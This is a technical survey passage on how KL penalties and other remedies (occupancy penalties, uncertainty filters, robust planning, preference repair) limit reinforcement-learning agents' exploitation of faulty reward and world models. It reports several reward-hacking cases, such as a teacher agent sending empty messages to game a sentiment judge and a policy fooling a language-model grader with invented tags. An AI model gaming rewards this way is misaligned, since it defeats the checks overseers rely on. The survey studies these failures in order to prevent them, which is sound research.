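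Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL cost of such a false gain can shrink to nothing. Their result applies when predicted returns under the reference are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. To raise the average by c, a policy can make values above t occur with probability c/t. This costs at most about

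(c/t) ln(1/P_ref(value > t)) nats.

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so producing rarer and larger values doesn't reduce the KL. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the KL falls towards zero. For example, suppose values above t have probability 1/t², which matches the figures above. If a policy produced errors of a billion instead of a million, and did so once in a million episodes, the false gain would still be 1,000, but the KL would fall from 0.02 to 0.00003 nats. Real return need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

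They also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the model makes errors only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors are normally distributed and average zero. Selecting for ever higher predictions then finds large errors instead of large true values. (The paper says that the average true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, but the point stands, because it stops growing.)

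Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models to see how likely this failure is in practice, and most of their tests suggested light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not test world models.

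The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. An agent that learns from sampled rollouts will almost never encounter a one-in-a-trillion event. An optimiser that follows gradients through a differentiable world model, as Byravan and colleagues' agent did, might move towards such an event without sampling it first. The theorem for policies assumes that each action has a fixed result. If the event instead depends on chance within the world model, the policy may be unable to make it much more likely.

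Bounding the predicted rewards prevents the unlimited gain. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. Pinsker's inequality then implies that a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the predicted return by at most 100 × √0.01, or 10, which is still a tenth of the range. Bounded rewards also still allow the earlier false transition worth 99.

The bound on reward must also be reasonably tight. DreamerV3's reward predictor is bounded, but only in the hundreds of millions. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem because its policy loss does not depend on the size of each advantage. Limiting rewards can cause other problems when large values are real. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for enormous gains or losses.

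### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Suppose each action changes a quantity by a random amount with standard deviation 1, and a new policy raises the average change by 0.1 relative to the reference policy. The KL divergence between the policies is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the quantity is on average 100 higher than under the reference policy, where its standard deviation is about 32. The KL divergence between the two state distributions is then 5 nats, the sum of the per-step divergences.

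*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent gave insulin, and its reward overweighted the cost of the drug. When a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level moved far outside the healthy range.

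They propose penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over an episode, with later steps discounted. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ p²/q − 1,

which grows much faster when the new policy visits something that the reference rarely does. Let r be the correlation between predicted and real reward over the states and actions that the reference visits, and let σ_pred and σ_real be their standard deviations there. If the new policy visits nothing that the reference never visits, then

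real gain/σ_real ≥ (1/r) [ predicted gain/σ_pred − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

This suggests maximising predicted reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_pred √(1 − r²). If the correlation is r = 0.9, a predicted gain of one standard deviation guarantees a real improvement as long as χ² is below 5.3. Almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

The million-point error shows how much the choice of divergence matters. If each episode is a single decision, and the real reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference and is independent of the error, the recommended λ is 1. The policy that causes the event once in 1,000 episodes has a χ² of 0.001²/10⁻¹², or 1,000,000, so the penalty is 1,000, which cancels the entire false gain. The KL was only 0.02. But the designer has to know r to choose λ. A sample of ordinary episodes would not include the one-in-a-trillion event, so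 predicted and real reward would appear to agree perfectly, and the formula would set λ to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulators with faulty rewards. In the traffic task, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the pandemic task it sets lockdown rules, and in the small grid world it waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true score over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

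| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

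With a well-chosen weight, the action-level KL penalty prevented the collapse in every task, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did so by leaving the policy about as good as the reference. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from penalising visited states as well as actions. In the grid world, switching from KL to χ² mattered more. When a language model answers a single prompt, the episode ends after one decision, so penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising visited states as well.

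These experiments used ordinary simulators, so the agents exploited faulty rewards rather than faulty transitions. *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a related penalty to an agent with a learned dynamics model. The penalty pulls the states and actions the policy visits in the long run towards those in the recorded data. The agent performed competitively on many datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, but comparing whole agents doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

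Estimating which states the agent will visit is also more difficult with a world model than with a simulator, because the estimate depends partly on the learned model. Suppose the model lets a robot pass through a wall between two places. If both places are common in the data, a penalty on visited states alone could miss the error. A penalty on states and actions together would be more likely to catch it, because driving into the wall is unusual.

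### References that learned by imitation

Dreamer 4, DiWA and PROWL all use a reference policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. A KL penalty towards such an *imitator* keeps the agent close to it, but the imitator can behave differently from the people who produced the recordings.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time. Training the imitator minimises KL(person ‖ imitator), which is only 0.01 nats here. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap becomes most dangerous in unfamiliar situations.

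The argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some new event occurs, and then follow a policy that earns almost the maximum reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event and the new policy. Until the event occurs, this explanation makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no amount of recorded behaviour can rule it out. The imitator must therefore give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the ordinary explanation.

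After the event, an agent that follows the new policy has a total KL from the imitator of at most about Δ ln 2 nats, however long the agent lives. If Δ is 20 bits, that is 14 nats. A policy that maximises reward can have a short description ("search for whatever earns the most"), even if its actions are complicated and no person would ever take them. More training data help only by including simple events that had not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

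One experiment tested part of this argument using the language model Mixtral as both the imitator and the environment. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when another network judged those replies to be positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design limited its total KL divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 nats.

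The trained teacher often sent empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. Once the conversation had become silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing it added very little divergence. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL budget. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

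As calculated earlier, a KL divergence of ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one of every 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from the imitator. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning the most reward and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

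The risk should be similar for a cloned policy inside a world model, although the experiment did not test this. If an imagined rollout reaches a state that no player ever visited, the clone still produces action probabilities, but the recordings provide little support for them, so a small KL from the clone is weak evidence of safety in that state.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three models give an action 1%, 0.5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the true model of the person is among those considered, the agent's KL from the person is no larger than its KL from the imitator. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator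 in practice. An ensemble of cloned policies might approximate it, but only if at least one member rules out the dangerous action.

### References that are poor or too broad

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference policy accurately copies bad behaviour. Suppose the reference makes a bad action 99 times as likely as a good one, and the model correctly predicts that the good action is worth 1 more. The new policy will still choose the bad action more often unless the penalty coefficient β is below 1/ln 99, or about 0.22.

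Ackermann and colleagues showed how this depends on the reward by training language models of two sizes on school mathematics problems. Either a rule-based checker or a small language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, answer checker | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
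| 1.5 billion parameters, answer checker | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, language-model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, language-model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the answer checker, the penalty lowered the smaller, weaker model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, which the policy could fool with extra brackets and invented tags, the penalty helped both models and kept the larger one from collapsing. The smaller model's scores are averages over three runs. This is the clearest evidence here on weak references, but the models differed in size as well as reference quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality.

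A KL penalty towards a random reference policy, like one towards Byravan and colleagues' fixed normal distribution, doesn't depend on whether an action is an exploit or a good move. If the reference chooses among four actions with equal probability, a policy that always takes the same action incurs a penalty of only ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, whichever action it is. A world model trained on random play, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, may also have little data on the states that a skilled policy reaches.

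One response is to let the reference improve with the policy. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference with the current policy in a summarisation task, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed weight they tried matched this result, although by the earlier calculation resetting the reference should be equivalent to using a smaller fixed weight. The path of training therefore mattered too. Resetting did worse on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 49.2%, against 52.8% with a fixed reference.

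### Reversals that no KL limit excludes

Even with a good reference policy and well-behaved errors, a world model can rank nearby policies incorrectly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this by looking at small changes to a policy. At any policy, unless the same direction of change increases both real and predicted value fastest, some small change raises predicted value and lowers real value. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

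With the exceptions described earlier, the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, a region in which every action probability can vary slightly. It still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem also covers the policies within a fixed KL of a reference policy if the reference gives every action some probability, though this is an inference and not a result in the paper. The KL is then zero at the reference and changes continuously around it, so every sufficiently similar policy lies within the limit.

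A tighter KL limit can still make the reversals smaller. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two policies that are each within δ nats of the reference in every state can differ in real value by at most 200√(δ/2). A limit of one millionth of a nat keeps any reversal below 0.15, out of a maximum return of 10. At 0.01 nats, the bound exceeds 10, so it no longer restricts the size of a reversal.

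The paper's condition on model error, the source of the earlier limit of 1/81, also gives a safe planning horizon. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, and let m be the model's largest error in any state and for any action, measured in total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both the model and reality if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

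H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/m) ].

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is ½(2 + √400), or 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. At the same tolerance, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√m, where m is the model error, so extending the horizon from 11 to 21 steps requires a model with a quarter of the error.

The formula is exact for the worst case, but a particular model may be safe over a much longer horizon. The formula also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. A KL penalty on the policy does not lengthen this guaranteed horizon, because m includes the model's errors on actions that the policy would never take.

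## How do other remedies compare with a KL penalty?

A KL penalty on the policy discourages it from reaching the world model's errors but doesn't correct them. Other remedies lower the predicted reward, plan for a worse model, correct the model or collect more data. Few experiments compare these remedies with a KL-regularised policy that uses the same world model and data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) ran the closest comparison in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, where they tested CURE, their method for deciding whether a planner can rely on a world model and what to do if it can't.

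### One KL planner, several fixes

Each of their tests is a single decision. The agent sees a scene, such as a robot arm and a target, and has a set of possible actions. A world model generates a video of what each action would lead to, and a utility function scores the outcome. The main planner then chooses action a in scene x with probability

π(a|x) ∝ π_data(a|x) exp(û(x,a)/β),

where π_data is an estimate of the recorded behaviour and û is the predicted utility. This is the closed-form solution for a KL penalty from earlier. Because there is only one decision to make, the planner can apply it directly, without training a policy.

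*Regret* is the real utility that a planner loses by not always choosing the best action. To bound it, let π* be the policy that always takes the best action a*, and let δ(a) be an action's real utility minus its predicted utility. Then

regret = E[û(a*) − û(π)] + E[Σ (π*(a) − π(a)) δ(a)],

where û(π) is the average predicted utility of the planner's choices. The last term equals the average, over the recorded data, of δ times the difference between the ratios π*/π_data and π/π_data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

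regret ≤ ε · ‖π*/π_data − π/π_data‖ + E[û(a*) − û(π)].

The double bars stand for the root mean square over the recorded data. The model error ε is the root mean square of δ after subtracting δ's average across the actions in each scene, because overrating every action equally doesn't change which action is chosen.

The first term multiplies model error by a mismatch in coverage. The second term is the predicted utility that the planner gives up. The second term is never positive for a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest predicted utility. A KL penalty can make it positive by keeping the planner close to recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues call this regularisation bias.

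Suppose the planner always takes a default action, but a rarer action is best. The mismatch is 2.3 if the rarer action makes up 25% of the data, 4.6 at 5%, and 14.2 at 0.5%. A KL penalty can't reduce this mismatch, because it comes from the best action being rare in the data. The penalty can only stop the planner from adding to it. If the planner wrongly took another action that also made up 0.5% of the data, the mismatch would rise from 14.2 to 20.

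Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so CURE's *certificate* compares the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate(b) = predicted advantage over b − ε̂ · coverage mismatch with b,

where ε̂ is an estimate of the model error from held-out recordings. CURE trusts the model if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every action. Otherwise it collects new clips of the actions that the data lack. It also chooses between ordinary training and *debiased* training, which gives rare actions more weight, and generates extra rollouts when several actions have similar scores.

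The table shows average regret in four sets of tests: a simulated ball game, a simulated robot arm, and a block-pushing task in simulation and on real video. A random action scores 1 and the best available action scores 0. The column headings give the share of recorded clips that depart from the default action. The rows with an asterisk had 300 extra clips at the lowest coverage.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
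|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.985 |
| KL planner | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| KL planner, debiased training | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| KL planner, more rollouts | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| KL planner, new clips* | 0.436 | not used | not used |
| Full CURE* | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |
| Cloning-regularised (TD3+BC)* | 0.657 | 0.497 | 0.337 |
| Batch-constrained (BCQ)* | 0.909 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
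| Advantage-weighted (AWR)* | 0.751 | 0.710 | 0.410 |
| Pessimistic: mean minus spread* | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Pessimistic: ten world models* | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |

With the same data, the KL planner did slightly better than the pessimistic rule that subtracts a multiple of the spread between rollouts, but the 95% intervals overlap except at the highest coverage. The planner roughly matched a pessimistic rule that needs ten world models, although that rule did slightly better at 5% coverage. On this evidence, a KL penalty and a pessimistic score offer similar protection.

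The cloning-regularised and batch-constrained methods did much worse, but the constraint is not their only difference from the KL planner. Advantage-weighted regression targets the same exponential formula as the KL planner, yet its regret was almost three times as high at 5% coverage. How an agent applies the formula and which β it uses may therefore matter as much as the formula itself.

Kim and colleagues also evaluated a greedy planner, but their main comparison leaves it out and doesn't vary β, so it can't show how much the KL term contributes. The improvement over recorded behaviour, from 0.991 to 0.693 at the lowest coverage, comes from using the world model at all.

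The effects of CURE's other parts are clearer. At 0.5% coverage, adding new clips cut the KL planner's regret from 0.693 to 0.436, far more than any other single change. At 5% coverage, debiased training and extra rollouts each did little alone but together reduced regret from 0.257 to 0.178. Debiased training helped in some tests and hurt in others, so part of CURE's advantage came from keeping the ordinary model where it worked better.

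A KL penalty can also make it harder to collect useful data, because a planner that stays near the existing data rarely tries the actions missing from it. On the simulated block-pushing task, regret was 0.41 with 300 clips sampled from the KL planner, 0.38 with 300 more clips of the recorded behaviour, and 0.30 with clips aimed at the missing actions.

On the same task, 22% of decisions passed the certificate, with an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Picking the same share of decisions by how closely the generated video matched the real one gave a regret of 0.49, higher than that of the decisions left out. The certificate is cautious, passing only 4% of decisions at the lowest coverage. It also depends on ε̂, the estimate of model error. In the earlier three-action example, the true model error would make the bound large enough to cover the false value of 10, but held-out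 recordings that missed the rare action would put ε̂ near zero.

### Penalising uncertainty

The pessimistic rules in CURE's tests derive from two 2020 offline agents, MOPO (Yu et al.) and MOReL (Kidambi et al.). According to Bhamidipaty et al., MOPO lowers the predicted return where an ensemble of models disagrees, and MOReL stops a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold.

The argument for such a penalty doesn't need a reference policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If the model's next-state distribution is wrong by a total variation distance of at most u(s,a), that step can inflate the predicted value by at most γu(s,a)/(1 − γ). Adding up the steps of an imagined rollout gives

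J_real(π) ≥ E_model[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − γ u(sₜ,aₜ)/(1 − γ) ) ].

An agent that maximises the right-hand side maximises a guaranteed lower limit on real return. The policy can move any distance from the recorded behaviour if the model is accurate there. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the weight on u is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Practical agents therefore use a tuned weight. They also use disagreement between models in place of u, which they can't measure.

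A KL penalty needs a reference policy that sometimes acts well, while an uncertainty penalty needs an uncertainty estimate that rises where the model is wrong. MABE used both, and removing the KL term hurt performance far more than removing the uncertainty penalty. However, its tests left out recordings of random behaviour, which are the hardest case for a reference policy cloned from the data.

In Dreamer-style models, the uncertainty estimate can fail. *Biased Dreams* found that disagreement soon dropped in rollouts from unfamiliar states while the real error kept growing. Rollouts from familiar states also accumulated error, but disagreement stayed low. The paper also examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's joint positions and speeds directly instead of working from images. When its predictions went wrong, they became unstable and disagreement rose with the error. Results from that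 kind of model, which MOPO used, may not carry over to models that learn from video.

The bound suggests one reason for the failure. Suppose a rollout makes one false jump into a familiar, rewarding region, and every later transition is accurate. Disagreement is then correctly low after the jump, so the penalty on the jump itself has to outweigh all the false reward that follows. The theoretical weight of 99 allows for this. With a weight of 1 and a jump error of 0.5, the policy receives a penalty of 0.5 once and then collects the false reward for the rest of the rollout. *Biased Dreams* suggests that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that the latent model may have to change.

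Liu, Peng and colleagues had more success with the same kind of signal in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. They added five small prediction networks to DreamerV3 and measured how much the networks disagreed at each step of a rollout. Their method flags a state if disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step, and discards any rollout in which it flags at least a quarter of the states. It also gives the agent a bonus reward for exploring uncertain states.

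On a motorway in the CARLA driving simulator, the full method earned an average reward of 476, against 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Its crashes were more severe in total, but about equal per metre driven. Filtering without the exploration bonus also beat DreamerV3. This is good evidence that disagreement can help in latent models. But the filter compares each rollout with other recent ones, so it could miss an exploit that spreads gradually through all of them. Liu and colleagues did not compare predicted with real return.

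The agent in Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, keeps uncertain transitions but learns less from them. If σ is the spread of predictions across several models and random samples, each imagined transition has weight

w = 1/(σ + 1)

in the loss for the value function. A spread of 1 halves a transition's influence. The agent solved 8 of 14 HumanoidBench tasks, against 5 for the better of two strong agents without world models.

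Unlike MOPO's penalty, this weighting isn't pessimistic. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, any positive weights leave the final value estimates unchanged. They present this as an advantage because it avoids bias when the model is right. It also means that if the only data about an action are false imagined transitions, a low weight only slows the learning of the false value. The agent learns online, so real experience can correct that value, but an offline agent would need something more. Khassanov's proposed penalty on disagreement about rewards would be pessimistic, but it hasn't been tested.

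### Planning for the worst nearby model

Robust planning applies the KL divergence to the transitions instead of the policy. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, consider every next-state distribution P that satisfies

KL(P ‖ P₀) ≤ ρ,

where P₀ is the fitted model's prediction for one state and action. They look for the policy with the highest return when the worst allowed P applies at every step.

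Searching through all these distributions would be impractical, but the change-of-measure inequality from earlier reduces the problem to one number. Take P as the new distribution, P₀ as the reference and −V as the error, where V is the value of the next state. For every positive λ, the inequality becomes

E_P[V] ≥ −λ log E_P₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λ KL(P ‖ P₀).

Since the KL divergence is at most ρ, the worst average value is

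max over λ of { −λ log E_P₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

The limit is exact because the worst distribution has the form P₀ exp(−V/λ), rescaled to sum to 1. It shifts probability towards bad outcomes in the same way that a KL-penalised policy shifts probability towards good actions.

Suppose the fitted model gives an action a 90% chance of success, worth 1, and a 10% chance of failure, worth 0. With ρ = 0.1 nats, the best λ is about 0.88. The formula then gives 0.831 − 0.088 = 0.743, so the agent plans as if the chance of success were 74%. This caution compounds. If a task needs ten such successes in a row, the fitted model predicts a 35% chance of completing it, but the robust value is 5%.

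The method offers little protection against a confident error. If the fitted model puts the chance of success at 99.9%, the same ρ lowers it only to about 96%. If the model gives failure zero probability, so does every distribution in the set, and the robust value stays at 1. A policy could therefore still exploit a model that assigns probability 1 to a robot passing through a wall.

Shi and Chi add a separate penalty for lack of data, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded samples for a state and action, so four times as many samples roughly halve it. With no samples, the penalty equals the maximum possible return and the estimated value falls to zero. This penalty does more to prevent exploitation of unfamiliar actions than the KL set, which stays the same size regardless of how much data there is. The KL set mainly protects against changes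 in the environment after data collection.

Their guarantee covers problems with finite numbers of states and actions. The data it requires grow in proportion to 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang (2026) proves tighter limits for an easier setting, where the learner can sample any state and action on request. For a KL radius between 0 and 1, the new upper limit improves on the best earlier one by at least a factor of order min{1/p_min, 1/(1 − γ)}, where γ is the discount factor. That could mean about 100 times less data if p_min is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, though sampling on request removes the coverage problem that makes offline learning hard.

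### A learned adversary

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bring worst-case planning to neural-network models. Their agent, ROMBRL, trains the policy to maximise return while an adversary changes the world model to minimise it. The adversary must satisfy

E_data[ KL(P_fitted ‖ P) ] ≤ ε,

where ε is now the allowed divergence. Two differences from Shi and Chi's set matter for exploitation. First, the KL runs in the other direction, so the adversary can introduce outcomes that the fitted model ruled out. If the fitted model is certain of success and the limit for that prediction is 0.1 nats, the adversary can lower the chance of success to exp(−0.1), or 90%. Second, the limit is an average over the recorded data. It says nothing directly about actions that never appear there, so the adversary can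 make them look bad, subject to how the network generalises. This encourages the policy to stay near the data without using a reference policy.

ROMBRL treats training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and takes the other's response into account. The policy moves first, so its gradient includes an estimate of how the adversarial world model would change in response. On a walking task, this gave a much higher return than alternating between policy and model updates.

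Chen, Xu and colleagues tested ROMBRL on 12 datasets from D4RL, adding noise to the robots' movements at test time. The table gives average scores over three training runs, where an expert scores 100. The averages for random recordings cover three datasets. MOBILE penalises uncertainty, RAMBO also trains against an adversarial model, and COMBO lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

| Agent | All 12 datasets, with noise | Random recordings, with noise |
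|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 77.7 | 30.8 |
| MOBILE | 70.7 | 26.7 |
| RAMBO | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| COMBO | 55.5 | 5.4 |

The right-hand column shows an advantage over a KL penalty, because three of these agents learned something useful from random behaviour, which would be a poor reference policy. Without noise, on the nine datasets that exclude random recordings, ROMBRL scored 92.8 and MOBILE 95.9, so planning for the worst case lowered the score slightly. In three simulated tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor, ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, against 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO.

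These experiments test robustness to noise. They don't compare predicted with real return, and they include no agent with a KL penalty on its policy. ROMBRL's theoretical guarantee is as loose as the earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, it guarantees a loss below 1 only if ε is below about 2.5 billionths of a nat, even with unlimited data and the best possible coverage.

### Repairing the model with preferences

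Robust planning allows for model errors without correcting them. RENEW, from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to remove them by asking which of two imagined transitions looks more realistic. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₀ and p₁, its predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

p₀/(p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to passing through a wall and 10% to stopping at it. A person asked to choose between these outcomes will pick stopping, but the model gives that choice only a 10% probability. Training on the person's answer raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through. RENEW collects more answers about states where an ensemble's predictions differ, since a policy is more likely to find an exploit there.

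Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of small mazes on 500 transitions and repaired them with 1,600 preference labels. In 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while questions about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In 20 × 20 mazes, RENEW raised it from 87.9% to 94.9%. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while random questions made it worse.

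In the same study, plain preference training needed about a million labels to learn a model from scratch as well as ordinary training did from 1,000 transitions. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the results don't show how well people would do. RENEW could also miss an error that the whole ensemble makes.

The study used no KL term and didn't train a policy in the repaired models. Better accuracy alone doesn't rule out exploitation. If a maze has 200 possible transitions, 97.2% accuracy leaves five or six wrong, and a policy could exploit even one of them if it creates a false shortcut.

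### Scoring the imagined video

HaWMPO, from Chen and colleagues, leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network to score its mistakes. To create training examples, they generated short clips from recorded actions and compared them with what really happened. The target combines four measures: similarity of visual features, depth, movement and image quality. The network then learns to predict a hallucination score H between 0 and 1 from the generated clip and its actions, without seeing the real outcome. During policy training, the reward becomes

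(1 − αH) · R,

where R is the original reward.

People had marked 18 of the 50 test clips as hallucinated. The network scored a random hallucinated clip above a random unmarked one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so, as with CURE, a sharp video did not indicate a correct prediction.

The benefit for the policy varied by task. Adding the score with α = 0.3 raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its goal tasks. With α = 1, success on the goal tasks was 66.2%. These differences may partly reflect HaWMPO's KL penalty.

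GRPO's normalisation limits the score's effect. If one rollout in a group of eight gets a reward for a false success and the other seven fail, α = 0.3 lowers that reward only from 1 to 0.7, even when H is 1. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in the same proportion, so the false success has an advantage of about 2.5 with or without the score. The score helps only when the group also contains a better rollout. With one real success, one false success and six failures, it changes the advantages of the two successes from 1.6 each to 2.0 for the real one and 1.2 for the false one. A KL penalty would still act when the false success is the group's only success, because it doesn't pass through this normalisation.

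### The remedies side by side

Most of these remedies act on different parts of the agent, so designers can combine them with a KL penalty, as MABE and HaWMPO do. The table also includes collecting new data, which WoVR and VLAW do as well, and the penalties on visited states from the previous section.

| Remedy | What it constrains or changes | What it needs | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
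| KL penalty towards recorded behaviour | The policy's actions | A reference that sometimes acts well | DiWA exploited its model without a similar cloning term; MABE's score fell 41% without the KL term | Errors on common actions; weak references |
| Penalty on visited states | The states and actions that the policy reaches | A reliable estimate of those visits | Large gain over an action-level KL in the glucose simulator | The estimate may depend on the faulty model |
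| Uncertainty penalty or filter | Imagined rewards or rollouts | Disagreement that rises with error | Filtering alone beat DreamerV3 in CARLA | Disagreement can fade while error grows |
| Worst-case planning | The transitions that the agent plans for | A set of models that includes the real environment | ROMBRL scored 77.7 with noise, against 70.7 for MOBILE | Too much caution; Shi and Chi's set keeps outcomes that the model rules out at zero |
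| Preference repair | The model's transitions | Reliable judgements of realism | RENEW raised maze accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% | Errors on which the ensemble agrees; no test of a trained policy |
| Hallucination score | Rewards for imagined clips | Real clips for training the score | HaWMPO gained 8.0 points on spatial tasks | A lone false success keeps its full advantage |
| New real data | Coverage | Safe and affordable trials | New clips cut the KL planner's regret from 0.693 to 0.436 | Unavailable in a strictly offline setting |
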